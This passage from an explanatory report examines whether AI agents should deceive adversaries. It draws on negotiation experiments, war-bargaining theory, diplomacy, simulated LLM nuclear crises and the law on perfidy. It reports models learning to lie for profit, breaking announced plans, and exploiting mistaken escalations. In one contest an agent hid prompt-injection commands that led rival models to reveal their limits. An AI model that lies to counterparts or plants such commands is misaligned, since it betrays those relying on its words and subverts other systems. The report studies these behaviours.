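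The sellers that bargained hardest didn't earn the most. Sellers trained with CISPO got such high prices that the average deal was slightly above the buyer's limit. Buyers had previously taken 63% of the gain, but now they lost money on average. However, the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell by 28 percentage points, and the sellers' share of the gain rose by only 18 points. Sellers trained with GRPO got lower prices but lost fewer deals, and their share of the gain rose by 31 points.

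When one model learned to play both roles against itself, the results resembled the bottom right corner of the sealed-bid table. The trained agents closed fewer deals than untrained ones. When the seller didn't know the buyer's limit, training with CISPO reduced the two sides' combined gain from 90% to 83% of what was available.

It's less clear that the lies produced the profits. Miceli-Barone and colleagues note that the training changed the offers more than the language. In a negotiation over salt, the buyer's limit was $6.17. The untrained seller opened at $5.50, while the trained one opened at $7.00 and closed at $6.50. Their opening messages were almost equally bland, and neither mentioned a limit. Yet the judge model gave the trained seller 0 for honesty and the untrained one 2, so higher asking prices may explain part of the measured fall in honesty.

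The researchers repeated the training using the profits directly instead of ranking each attempt against others at the same negotiation. With CISPO, the trained buyer still lowered the price by 40% of the gap, compared with 46% before, but its honesty score fell by only 0.18 instead of 0.36. This suggests an agent can learn to strike much better deals without becoming as dishonest as the first version did. It doesn't show what a fully honest agent could earn, since no version had a rule against lying.

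### Competing for a contract

An agent may also lie to win a customer from a rival. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents compete for a client's contract in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played both the client, which saw only the bidders' claims, and an auditor, which could compare those claims with the profiles. Six models played the bidders.

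Permission to deceive made little difference to who won. Without any instruction about honesty, each model already made at least one false claim in 84% or more of its single-round bids. With permission, GPT-5 deceived in 78% of its turns, up from 64%, but its win rate rose only from 6% to 8%. No model's win rate rose by more than 4 percentage points, which is two contracts out of 50. When the bidders could question each other over several rounds, the reported win rate was lower with permission in six of seven pairings and unchanged in the seventh. These pairings are harder to interpret because the permission seems to have applied to both bidders, and one can win more contracts only if the other wins fewer or the client rejects fewer bids.

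The results changed when agents could learn from experience. After a session, each agent reviewed what both sides had said and who had won, then rewrote its own instructions once. Among agents that had not been given permission to deceive, win rates rose by 16 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model, with GPT-5's going from 6% to 48%. Their share of deceptive turns rose by 12 to 20 points. In their private reflections, agents often explicitly chose to deceive, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 80% of its turns.

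These agents may have won more because they lied more, or they may have learned to write better bids and also lied more. Ying and colleagues tried to separate the two by steering some agents toward honesty as they revised their instructions. With this steering, Gemini won every contract and used deception in only about 40% of its turns, compared with 82% without it. But the steered agents made more false claims in those turns, which weakens the result as evidence that honesty can win. Gemini and Kimi-K2 made more than five a session, compared with fewer than four for unsteered agents. The researchers interpret the higher count as a sign that honest bidding takes more rhetorical effort, but they define it as a count of falsehoods. None of the groups was honest enough to show how refusing to lie would affect an agent's chances of winning.

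The researchers' claim that deception transfers better to new situations also rests on a small sample. They took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Qwen3-Max won all nine when steered toward deception and six when steered toward honesty. Every contest ended when the client chose, so the client never found out whether the winner could do the work. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that they left out long-term reputation. Outside the simulation, a firm that wins a contract by inventing a capability will usually have to deliver it.

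### Larger contests

In more than 25,000 business-school negotiations between models, Zhu and colleagues found that a side with a higher lie rate than its opponent tended to take a larger share of the gain. Compared with equal lie rates, the largest possible difference was associated with an extra 3.2 percentage points for the side that lied more, or about $0.97 of the $30 between the manufacturer's limit and the supplier's.

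The association between lying and better results may not be causal, because models that bargain well may also be the ones that bluff. Some models did well with few lies, such as Grok 4, which lied in about 11% of cases and still got competitive results. Zhu and colleagues also found that sides with better reputation scores took less of the gain. However, a model assigned those scores by judging the transcripts, and it may have given higher scores to agents that conceded more.

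Lies were more common when price was the only thing to discuss. o4-mini's lie rate was 6% in negotiations over several issues and 47% in haggling over a single price, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 23% and 50%. The researchers suggest that a haggler has little to argue with except stories about costs, urgency and rival quotations, which the other side can't check. When there are several issues, both sides can also gain from exchanging accurate information. A job candidate who cares about the start date and a recruiter who cares about salary can each give way on the point that matters less to them, but only if they learn what the other wants.

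*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a contest in which 253 participants from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI agents. The organisers then ran over 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Agents told to be friendly and build rapport reached more deals and did better on every main measure. Agents told to be dominant earned more when they reached a deal, but created less value for the two sides together. The organisers didn't measure lying, and a friendly agent can lie as easily as a cold one, so these results are better evidence about manner than about honesty.

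The agent that was best at claiming value for itself in the contest relied on prompt injection rather than on false claims about its own position. It hid commands in its messages that the other models mistook for instructions to follow. Its targets revealed their bargaining positions, and it then pressed them whenever they offered less than those positions allowed. It ranked in the bottom 4% for how satisfied its counterparts were.

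A different agent had the best overall result. Its instructions were to prepare at length before the negotiation, work out its priorities and the lowest terms it would accept, and keep this reasoning hidden from the other side. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for claiming value and the 97th for its counterparts' satisfaction. A ban on lies would allow this kind of withholding. The negotiations were single encounters, so neither agent faced a counterpart that remembered a previous meeting.

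### What people tell their agents to do

Even if lying brings in little money, people may want agents that do it. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked people how willing they would be to authorise 17 bargaining tactics, from 1 (never) to 7 (certainly). The researchers classed three kinds of tactic as deceptive: misrepresentation, withholding information, and feigned or strategic displays of anger and disappointment.

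This report does not count withholding information as deception, and participants also treated the two differently. In all three of the team's studies, their average willingness to withhold information, for example by hiding their real limit, was above 5. Their average willingness to misrepresent, for example by exaggerating their alternatives to a deal, was between 3.5 and 3.8, just under the middle of the scale. So the average participant was comfortable with an agent keeping its $100 limit secret, but slightly reluctant to let it invent an $80 quotation.

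In the first study, 741 people imagined negotiating over something important, such as a house. Half pictured doing it themselves and half pictured programming an agent to do it. Those programming an agent were more willing to use deceptive tactics overall (4.17 versus 3.86). The difference was mostly among people with little negotiating experience. In the second study, with 173 people, the difference was in the same direction but too small to rule out chance. Earlier experiments by another team found that people treat others more fairly when they act through a program, so the question isn't settled.

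The third study tested whether meeting a tough opponent makes people want a more deceptive agent. In it, 190 people chose their agent's tactics, spent ten minutes dividing 20 items with a program that supposedly represented another participant, and then chose their tactics again. Some programs demanded nearly everything and conceded slowly, while others made fair offers throughout. Some were polite and some were rude. None lied or withheld information when asked.

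Willingness to use deceptive tactics rose from 4.10 to 4.32 after a tough opponent and fell from 4.30 to 3.99 after a fair one. The two changes were reliably different from each other, but only the fall was statistically significant by itself (p = 0.03, compared with p = 0.16 for the rise). The better-supported finding is that fair treatment made people want a more honest agent. The opponent's politeness made no measurable difference.

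The tough programs also earned more, averaging 36.6 points compared with 32.0 for the fair ones. They did this by starting high and conceding slowly, while answering every question honestly.

*We're more willing to use deceptive tactics* (Young, 2020) summarises the researchers' advice that designers make agents more deceptive after a tough negotiation, since users might otherwise be dissatisfied. An agent built that way would treat a hard opening price as a reason to lie. It would lie to its next counterpart for driving a hard bargain, even if that counterpart was as honest as the programs in the experiment. If both sides used such agents, hard but honest bargaining by one could lead both to lie, and neither could then rely on what the other said about its limit.

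## How does deception make a conflict harder to end?

A government that disbelieves an honest warning or offer may start a war that neither side wants, or keep one going. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that this can happen even when the leaders on both sides are rational and know that fighting is wasteful.

Fearon illustrates the waste with two sides dividing $100. Each can agree to a split or pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if one side would win with probability p, and fighting would cost it a fraction c of the prize and its enemy a fraction d, both prefer peace whenever that side's share lies between p − c and p + d. Such a range always exists if fighting costs something, the prize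 can be divided and leaders don't enjoy gambling.

Fearon finds two explanations for war convincing. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to misrepresent them. The other, which he calls a commitment problem, is that neither side can trust the other to keep a deal.

Secrecy alone would not prevent a settlement, because the two sides could tell each other what they know. But a side that wants better terms has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and a side planning a surprise attack has a reason to hide the plan. Fearon takes a simple bargaining model and lets one side make a claim with no penalty for lying. He shows that unless the listener picks its demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war stays the same.

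### A dispute over a prize worth 1

Suppose A and B are disputing a territory worth 1, and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A is either strong, with a 0.8 probability of winning a war, or weak, with a 0.4 probability, and only A knows which. B makes one offer, and A either accepts it or fights.

War is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to a strong A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to a weak one, so B has two sensible offers. If B offers 0.7, both types accept and B keeps 0.3. If B offers 0.3, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.7, but a strong A fights and B gets 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If q is the chance that A is strong, the low offer gives B an average of 0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q = 0.7 − 0.6q, which is more than 0.3 when q is below two thirds.

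If A is equally likely to be strong or weak, B offers 0.3 and a strong A fights. War breaks out half the time, and the two sides then lose 0.2 between them, so the average loss is 0.1. If B could believe what A said about its strength, it would offer 0.7 to a strong A and 0.3 to a weak one, and there would be no war.

B would get all the savings from avoiding war. A receives 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak, whether or not B believes it, so A gains nothing by becoming believable. This result depends on B being able to set the terms. If the two sides split the savings, a strong A would get 0.8 and would have a reason to want B's trust.

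Now suppose the chance that A is strong is 0.8. B offers 0.7 whether A is strong or weak, and nobody fights. A weak A that admitted its weakness would get 0.3, a loss of 0.4. Since A is weak one time in five, believable statements about its strength would move an average of 0.08 from A to B without preventing any wars.

| Chance that A is strong | Are A's statements believable? | A's average | B's average | Average waste |
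|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | No | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Yes | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 |

Uncertainty about A's strength causes wars when B thinks A is probably bluffing, but only changes the terms of peace when B thinks A is probably strong. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues more broadly that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is much like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

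A weak A can get the 0.7 without lying by refusing to discuss its strength, as long as a strong A would refuse too. But if strong sides usually disclosed their strength and B could believe them, B would take silence as a sign of weakness.

### Proving strength by fighting

An action can persuade B when words can't, but only if a weak A would be unwilling to take it. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public threats that would embarrass a leader who backed down. He argues that the most persuasive actions are often those that create a real danger of war, because a side willing to fight fears them less.

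The example shows how large that danger may have to be. Suppose B splits the savings once it is convinced whether A is strong or weak, so that a strong A gets 0.8 and a weak one 0.4. A can mobilise its army, which starts a war with probability r and otherwise convinces B that A is strong. A weak A that mobilised would expect 0.3r + 0.8 × (1 − r). This is less than the 0.4 it gets by admitting weakness only if r is above 0.8, so mobilising proves strength only if it leads to war more than four times in five. A strong A would still mobilise at that level of risk, because it would expect about 0.72, slightly more than the 0.7 it gets from certain war.

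During a war, B also learns about A's strength from the results of battles. Suppose B thought the two types were equally likely, both types would have fought the opening battle, and the strong type again had a 0.8 chance of winning it and the weak type 0.4. If A wins, the probability that it is strong rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds, the point at which the generous offer becomes as good for B as the harsh one. If A loses, the probability falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or one quarter, and B holds out for the harsh terms. B would have learned more from a statement it could rely on than from the battle, without any loss of life.

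### July 1914 and the Russo-Japanese War

Fearon's main historical case is the crisis that led to the First World War. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg worried that France and Britain might think German mobilisation was a bluff and back Russia as a bluff of their own.

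Germany also misled Britain. Bethmann didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he pretended to go along with British proposals for a mediation conference and avoided asking directly what Britain would do in a war. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany would have found it harder to back down. This example is weaker if Germany wanted the war anyway, as an important school of historians holds.

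Secrecy can contribute to a war without any lie, as it did between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at even if Japan attacked at once. These estimates could not both be right. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, and most historians think it would have accepted a compromise over Korea and Manchuria. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of their army, and Japan could not explain how it meant to win without spoiling the plan. A ban on lies would have changed little by itself. A government that Russia already trusted might have been able to convince it that its army was stronger than it looked while keeping the plan secret.

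### Bluffs that prevent a war

In the offer game, a weak A that is honest loses territory but avoids war, because B can always offer it less. Concealment can prevent a war when the two sides can't make a new deal. Suppose A holds 0.7 of the territory and B holds 0.3, and B can only attack or leave things as they are. Attacking a weak A is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to B, and attacking a strong A is worth 0.1.

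If B thinks A is strong with probability 0.6, an attack is worth 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26, less than the 0.3 B already has, so B doesn't attack. If B knew A's strength, it would attack whenever A was weak, and fighting would waste 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 on average. When the probability that A is strong is below one half, the effect reverses. B then attacks both strong and weak opponents because it can't tell them apart, and honest statements would spare the strong ones.

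Bluffing can deter an attack, which is the strongest reason for letting an agent mislead an attacker. But as in the offer game, silence can also deter an attacker if strong defenders stay silent too. A weak defender needs to make a false claim only when B would take its silence for weakness.

Honesty also doesn't remove commitment problems. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Even if neither hides anything and each sincerely promises to leave the other alone, both still have a reason to break the promise. An agent can promise a ceasefire and mean it, then attack when its position improves, much as Cicero promised support in Diplomacy and then recalculated its plans. Peace in such cases would require an agent to keep its promises as well as mean them.

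### Do diplomats believe each other?

Fearon's result about free announcements applies to a single dispute, and he notes that repeated dealings can change it. The political scientist Anne Sartori develops this possibility in *The Might of the Pen* (2003). She models diplomacy as cheap talk in a game that never ends, in which similar states face different situations over time. A state caught bluffing is less able to communicate for a while afterwards and less likely to get what it wants, so states have a reason to save their threats for the issues they care about and to admit when they don't care. These admissions matter because, if no state ever conceded that an issue was not worth fighting over, the other side would learn nothing from a claim that one was.

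For *Diplomacy* (2017), Robert Trager coded the conclusions that British diplomats drew about other governments' intentions in Foreign Office documents from 1855 to July 1914. He found that private conversations did change their minds. Maddux, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Roundtable XI-16*, describe the four ways he thinks this happens. A government can make a demand so large that it gives up the chance of a compromise, or threaten something that would damage its relations with the listener. It can promise support to a smaller ally, which may then drag it into a war. Or it can reveal to one government that it fears a conflict with another, which lets the listener exploit its difficulty.

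In 1859, for example, Austrian forces and those of the kingdom of Piedmont-Sardinia faced each other near their border. One proposed compromise was for both sides to pull back. Austria privately insisted that the Piedmontese pull back first, and the British ambassador concluded that it would accept nothing less.

Sending these private messages does the sender no direct harm, but it is risky. Austria might have ended up with a war instead of the compromise. Trager's evidence therefore fits Fearon's argument better than it first appears to, since words persuade mainly when a bluffer would risk something by using them. In *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2024), Trager writes that threats between strongly opposed states sometimes can't change what the other side thinks if they do the sender no direct harm.

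The roundtable reviewers praised the book but questioned how far the records supported its argument. Sartori pointed out that diplomats also write to impress their superiors and promote the policies they prefer. Todd Hall noted that a message nobody took seriously may have left no trace in the files, which would make diplomacy look more persuasive than it was. He also observed that European diplomats of the period shared rules and expectations that other adversaries may not. Language models acting for governments or companies would not necessarily share such an understanding.

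Even a sincere gesture that harms the person making it may fail to convince an adversary. When the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat visited Israel in 1977, his foreign minister resigned, and the peace that followed led the Arab League to expel Egypt and extremists to assassinate him. Marcus Holmes, another of the reviewers, notes that Israeli defence officials still worried that the visit was a trick, and that the Israeli leader, Menachem Begin, remained unconvinced. Sadat did get his peace agreement, so initial disbelief doesn't rule out a later settlement.

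Statistical evidence also suggests that states remember how others have acted. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) found that a state's past actions were closely connected to whether others later started disputes with it, even in different circumstances. The study measured conduct in general, so it is weaker evidence about reputations for honesty than about reputations for standing firm.

### A game in which agents announce their attacks

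Announcements can be useful even when many of them are false. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of GPT-5-mini manage industry, armies and a shared natural environment for up to 40 turns. An agent could attack a neighbour and seize its industry, but all the agents lost if they used up the environment. The researchers also falsely told the agents that green industry could restore the environment, when it could only slow the damage.

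In most versions of the game, each agent could announce whom, if anyone, it would attack on the next turn. The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did. Agents that had no permission to lie acted against their announcements 44% of the time. When the prompt told them they were allowed to lie, the rate rose to 65%.

These figures probably overstate how often the agents lied. An agent announced its plan on one turn and acted on the next, by which time its neighbours' armies might have changed, so some mismatches may be changes of mind. But the higher rate after permission suggests that many of the mismatches were deliberate.

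Announcements still went with fewer environmental collapses, which happened in 7% of runs with them and 40% of runs without. But the agents fought slightly more when they had announcements, averaging 334 attacks per run instead of 303, and the share that survived fell from 65% to 35%. The researchers conclude that announcements reorganised the fighting instead of reducing it. Collapses may have fallen partly because fewer agents were left to do damage, so the drop isn't clear evidence that the agents learned to cooperate.

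Agents that were allowed to lie attacked more than those that weren't, but more of them survived, and they preserved more of the environment. When agents could see how truthful each neighbour had been, the overall rate of false announcements hardly changed, but the environment didn't collapse in any run.

So many false announcements may have done so little harm because most were threats that the agent didn't carry out, or announcements of an attack on one neighbour followed by an attack on another. Permission doubled the second kind, from 17% to 34% of all announcements. Ceasefires depend on promises of peace, and agents that often made these false announcements rarely promised peace and then attacked. Such cases made up only 0.4% to 2% of all announcements, though the share of peace promises that agents broke must be higher. All the agents were copies of one small model in one game, and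 a different model might break peace promises more often.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne (2026) ran a harsher test in *AI Arms and Influence*, using a crisis in which one bad guess could end the game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action that didn't have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scores each option, giving 450 to the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 to all-out war.

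On average, signals matched actions about 70% of the time. Claude's signals were accurate 84% of the time when it took minor actions, but it went further than it had announced in 70% of its middle-level actions and 60% of its highest-level ones. Its opponents could see this record but didn't adjust. Gemini matched its signals only half the time, and its opponents came to distrust it.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and acted with restraint. Opponents rated it highly for following through on its stated aims, but it lost all four games against other models, although it had more nuclear weapons. Payne concludes that opponents attacked because they trusted it not to respond. Its position resembled that of the weak side that admits its weakness in the offer game. But GPT-5.2 also lost because it held back, and an agent can be honest about a firm intention to fight.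 It also wasn't consistently honest. In one of these games, Claude described it as a systematic bluffer because it kept doing less than it had threatened.

In one simulated game, GPT-5.2's empty threats made it harder for Gemini to see a real one coming. Gemini had watched GPT-5.2 make threats and then do less, including on the second-to-last turn, when it signalled 350 and did 80. Gemini cited that gap and predicted a conventional attack on the final turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear strike, and one of the accidents built into the simulation turned it into all-out war.

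The accidents show where an honest message might have helped. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model, so the other side saw what looked like a deliberate escalation. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. Some models treated the misunderstanding as an advantage, and in one game Gemini planned to exploit its opponent's belief that it was more reckless than it was. Sincerely admitting the mistake would help both sides, but an aggressor could make the same claim about a deliberate attack.

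Threats rarely worked. Opponents backed off after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, and the few threats that worked came from models that had already carried one out. Payne also argues that conflict sped up when both sides were credible, but his evidence is mixed and comes from one game per pairing. Two copies of Claude, both rated highly credible, used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and finished by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2, rated just as credible, played all 40 turns. Two copies of Gemini, which gave each other low credibility ratings, reached the nuclear level on the first turn.

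The simulation can't show whether a model would believe a peace offer, because no model made one. Across all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from minor ones to surrender. The most conciliatory move they made was returning to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. An agent that never offers terms will prolong a war even if it is honest.

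### If enemies discount talk anyway

Much of this evidence supports an objection to a ban on deceiving adversaries. German leaders discounted the Russian warnings in 1914, Israeli officials doubted Sadat, and Payne's models mostly ignored threats. If enemies already disregard what they hear, a lie does little further damage and a ban protects little.

How much an enemy should discount a claim depends on how many speakers would lie, and the offer game shows how much lying can occur without war. Suppose A is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong A always says it is strong, a share s of weak ones falsely say the same, and the rest admit they are weak. When B hears a claim of strength, the chance that it is true is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5s) = 1 / (1 + s), which stays above two thirds as long as s is below one half. In that range, B offers 0.7 to everyone who claims to be strong and 0.3 to everyone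 else, and there is no war.

B should still act on claims of strength even if nearly half of weak sides lie, although each liar gains 0.4 at B's expense. Once more than half of weak sides lie, B goes back to offering 0.3 to everyone, strong sides fight, and the liars gain nothing.

The objection holds when almost every weak side lies, because a single agent that stopped lying would change nothing unless B could tell it apart from the others. It fails if a ban would cut the share of liars from, say, 60% to 40%, because that drop would end the wars in this example. When most sides are already honest, one more liar does no visible harm and gains 0.4, so every agent has a reason to want an exception for itself.

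The margin is also narrower when B starts out more sceptical. If only one A in four is strong, B stops acting on claims of strength once more than one in six weak sides lie. A few more lies can therefore do the most damage with adversaries who already expect bluffs.

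## Which deceptions of an opponent do law and ethics already allow?

The law of war lets an army lie to its enemy about the size of its forces, the date of an invasion or the position of its guns. It doesn't let an army exploit the protections the law provides, for example by faking a surrender in order to attack. Many people also accept some lies in bargaining and most lies to a violent attacker, but for different reasons, not all of which apply to an AI agent.

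### Perfidy and ruses

Article 37 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (ICRC, 1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, limits deception in war. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. A soldier commits perfidy by leading an enemy to believe that the law of war protects the enemy, or requires the enemy to protect someone else, while intending to betray that belief. The article gives four examples: pretending to surrender or to negotiate under a flag of truce, pretending to be wounded or sick, pretending to be a civilian, and using the signs or uniforms of the United Nations or a neutral country to claim protection. A soldier can commit perfidy without speaking, for example by lying still as if wounded and then shooting an enemy who comes to help.

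The same article permits ruses, which mislead an adversary or tempt him to act recklessly without breaking the law of war or inviting him to rely on its protections. It lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. Giving the enemy a false invasion date is a lie on the traditional definition, so the law of war permits some acts that a ban on lies would forbid. The law is closer to a ban on deception in certain kinds of message.

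### Why a false surrender does more harm than a decoy

Under Article 41, soldiers may not attack anyone who clearly shows that he wants to surrender, as long as he does nothing hostile and doesn't try to escape. Suppose that accepting a real surrender is worth 1 to a unit, because it avoids a fight, and accepting a false one is worth −9, because the unit walks into an ambush. If a share f of white flags are false, accepting is worth (1 − f) − 9f = 1 − 10f on average, which is positive only if fewer than one flag in ten is false. Above that level, a unit is safer if it illegally keeps shooting, even when most of the people it shoots meant to surrender.

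Decoys create doubt too, but that doubt does little harm to anyone who needs to be believed. An enemy who learns that half the tanks he sees are wooden will also doubt the real ones, which suits the army that owns them.

Misinformation is harder to judge. If a government broadcasts false invasion dates, its enemy may also ignore a true warning, much as German leaders discounted Russian warnings in 1914. Believable statements about strength prevented wars in the offer game, but the law protects only enemies' ability to talk and does little to make what they say believable.

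The treaty relies on inspection as well as trust for medical aircraft, though nobody can inspect a white flag in the same way. If an aircraft presented as medical flies over territory the enemy controls, the enemy may order it to land, inspect it, and seize it if it turns out not to be medical.

The law treats espionage differently. The Protocol leaves the existing rules on spying in place, but a soldier captured while spying out of uniform loses the right to be a prisoner of war. If he spies in enemy territory and rejoins his own forces before he is captured, he keeps that right. The law tolerates spying but leaves the risk to the spy. An AI agent has no prisoner-of-war status to lose, so this deterrent wouldn't affect it.

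### What the ban on perfidy leaves out

Article 37 applies only if the deception ends in death, injury or capture. According to *Treachery and Perfidy*, a US Army training text, the Red Cross could not win enough support for an absolute ban on perfidy. Other articles forbid some deceptions regardless of the result. Article 38 forbids deliberate misuse of the flag of truce and improper use of the red cross. Article 39 forbids wearing the enemy's uniform while attacking or to shield military operations.

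Criminal law is narrower in one respect. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers treacherous killing and wounding but not treacherous capture, according to the Case Matrix Network, which publishes guidance on proving war crimes. To convict someone of misusing a flag of truce, the prosecution has to show that he pretended to want negotiations. One piece of evidence the Case Matrix Network suggests is that he approached an enemy position under the flag intending to attack. According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law, perfidious use of the red cross emblem is also a war crime.

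These limits matter for AI agents, which are more likely to use messages than physical signals such as white flags. CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, sets out four conditions that a cyber operation must meet to count as perfidy under customary law. The operation must concern a protection that the law of war specifically gives, not one based only on morality or other law. It must invite the adversary to rely on that protection, the attacker must intend to betray the adversary, and the result must be death or injury. The ICRC would also include capture, but the United States would not. An operation that affects only computer networks or damages only property doesn't count.

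Suppose an agent emails an enemy headquarters to propose ceasefire talks and attaches malware. If the malware only wipes files, this isn't perfidy, because it doesn't kill, injure or capture anyone. Article 38 forbids misusing a flag of truce whatever the result, but an email isn't obviously a flag. An agent could therefore obey the law of perfidy and still make enemies hesitate to open sincere ceasefire proposals, just as false white flags make soldiers hesitate to accept surrenders.

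Older writers would probably have condemned it. *Law-of-War Perfidy*, an article in the Military Law Review, quotes the jurist Pierino Belli, who wrote in 1563 that "faith must be kept with an enemy" and that deceptions without treachery were allowable. The article argues that twentieth-century treaties turned "perfidy" from a widely understood word for betrayal into a technical term that covers much less. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* also criticizes the present rules, which it says don't achieve the ban's purpose of stopping the abuse of legal protections from eroding the law.

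### Lies to enemies and promises to enemies

Hugo Grotius gave a reason for the distinction that doesn't depend on any treaty. In *What is Lawful in War*, a chapter of his treatise on war and peace, he starts with deceptive actions. When Joshua's men pretended to run away at Ai, the enemy took this for fear, but Grotius argues that Joshua had never owed them any particular way of marching. He also finds nothing wrong with the Romans besieged in the Capitol throwing loaves into the enemy's camp to hide their hunger. He even approves of wearing the enemy's uniform, which Article 39 now restricts.

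Grotius treats words more strictly, because people who share a language have tacitly agreed to use it in its ordinary sense. He says a lie violates the listener's right to judge freely, which rests on that agreement. But the listener may give up that right by consenting, or another right may override it.

*On Good Faith Between Enemies* argues that war may change or reduce the duty to speak truthfully, because that duty exists before the war starts. A promise made to an enemy creates a new right, which the enemy holds even though both sides know they are at war. A commander may therefore tell the enemy falsely that reinforcements have arrived, but if he promises to stop shelling at noon, he has to stop. Asking for a parley implies a promise that both sides will be safe while they talk, so an ambush at a parley breaks a promise, unlike a decoy.

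Grotius considers the objection that criminals have forfeited the right to have promises to them kept. He answers that a government that negotiates with pirates has stopped treating them as criminals for that purpose, and must keep its word. In his view, a promise that pirates extract through fear isn't binding, but someone who offers a ransom for a captured friend is bound by it, because nobody forced him to make the offer.

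Grotius argues that in a declared war, even a promise made out of fear is binding. Losing sides nearly always accept terms because they are afraid, so if fear cancelled promises, wars could never end. But one side need not keep its promise if the other has broken the conditions of the same treaty, and a promise extracted from an ambassador by seizing him isn't binding.

Grotius's distinction between statements and promises doesn't settle how to treat every message in a negotiation. Suppose an agent arranging a ceasefire writes, "My government has authorised me to sign," when it hasn't. His rule for enemies might permit this lie because it is a statement about a present fact, yet it would wreck the talks just as a broken promise would. Grotius also says that people making a contract should disclose everything necessary to carry it out. A rule for agents would need to explicitly include the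 authority to sign in that duty.

Immanuel Kant's essay on perpetual peace replaces the line with a test of consequences. His sixth preliminary article forbids a state at war to commit acts that would make mutual confidence impossible in the peace that follows. His examples are using assassins or poisoners, breaking the terms of a surrender, and encouraging treason in the enemy state. Only the broken surrender is plainly a broken promise. Grotius also condemned persuading an enemy's subjects to betray their ruler, reasoning that anyone who urges a crime shares the guilt, but he allowed a commander to use deserters who came voluntarily.

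Kant's test rules out the ceasefire email, since an enemy who opened it would have good reason to distrust the next proposal. The test is harder to apply than Article 37, because an agent would have to predict which tricks the enemy could forgive just when it had the strongest incentive to use one. A fixed list leaves more gaps, but an agent would find it harder to justify breaking.

The need to make peace later also gives little reason to be honest with an adversary if nobody expects to make peace with them. A government that intends to destroy an enemy, or a householder who never expects to see the burglar again, has little use for the enemy's trust. Both may be wrong. The government may fail to win outright and then need the trust it has lost.

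### Consent in bargaining

Unlike an enemy, a bargainer may have agreed to let others fool him. People who defend bluffing in business often compare it to poker. Fraud law allows some bluffing, because someone who sues for fraud under the common law has to show, among other things, that he relied on the false statement. If no sensible buyer relies on a car dealer's claim about the lowest price he will take, the claim isn't fraud, even if it is false. Lawyers use the term "puffing" for sales talk that nobody should rely on.

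In 2021, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University extended this reasoning to chatbots in *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*. Their test is whether the speaker has invited the listener's trust. In their example, a used-car dealer says that nobody in the area can buy the car for less than $25,000 and offers it for $24,500. The buyer replies that his budget is $20,000. Both are lying, but the researchers hold that neither does wrong, because neither takes the other's figures at face value. But if the dealer falsely says that mechanics have recently certified the airbags, he betrays trust that he invited.

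The researchers treat the dealer's first claim as a statement about the dealer's limit, but it is worded as a fact about prices in the area. That makes it an awkward example of their own rule, and as hard to excuse as the purchasing agent's invented quotation of $80.

The researchers also argue that lying about limits usually leaves both sides better off. If each side revealed its limit, they say, the seller would insist on the buyer's highest price and the buyer on the seller's lowest, and the talks would collapse. This explains why bargainers need to keep their limits secret, but not why they need to lie about them. The researchers themselves describe how offers and counteroffers gradually reveal limits. In the sealed-bid game, both sides shaded their bids and ended up worse off than if they had bid honestly.

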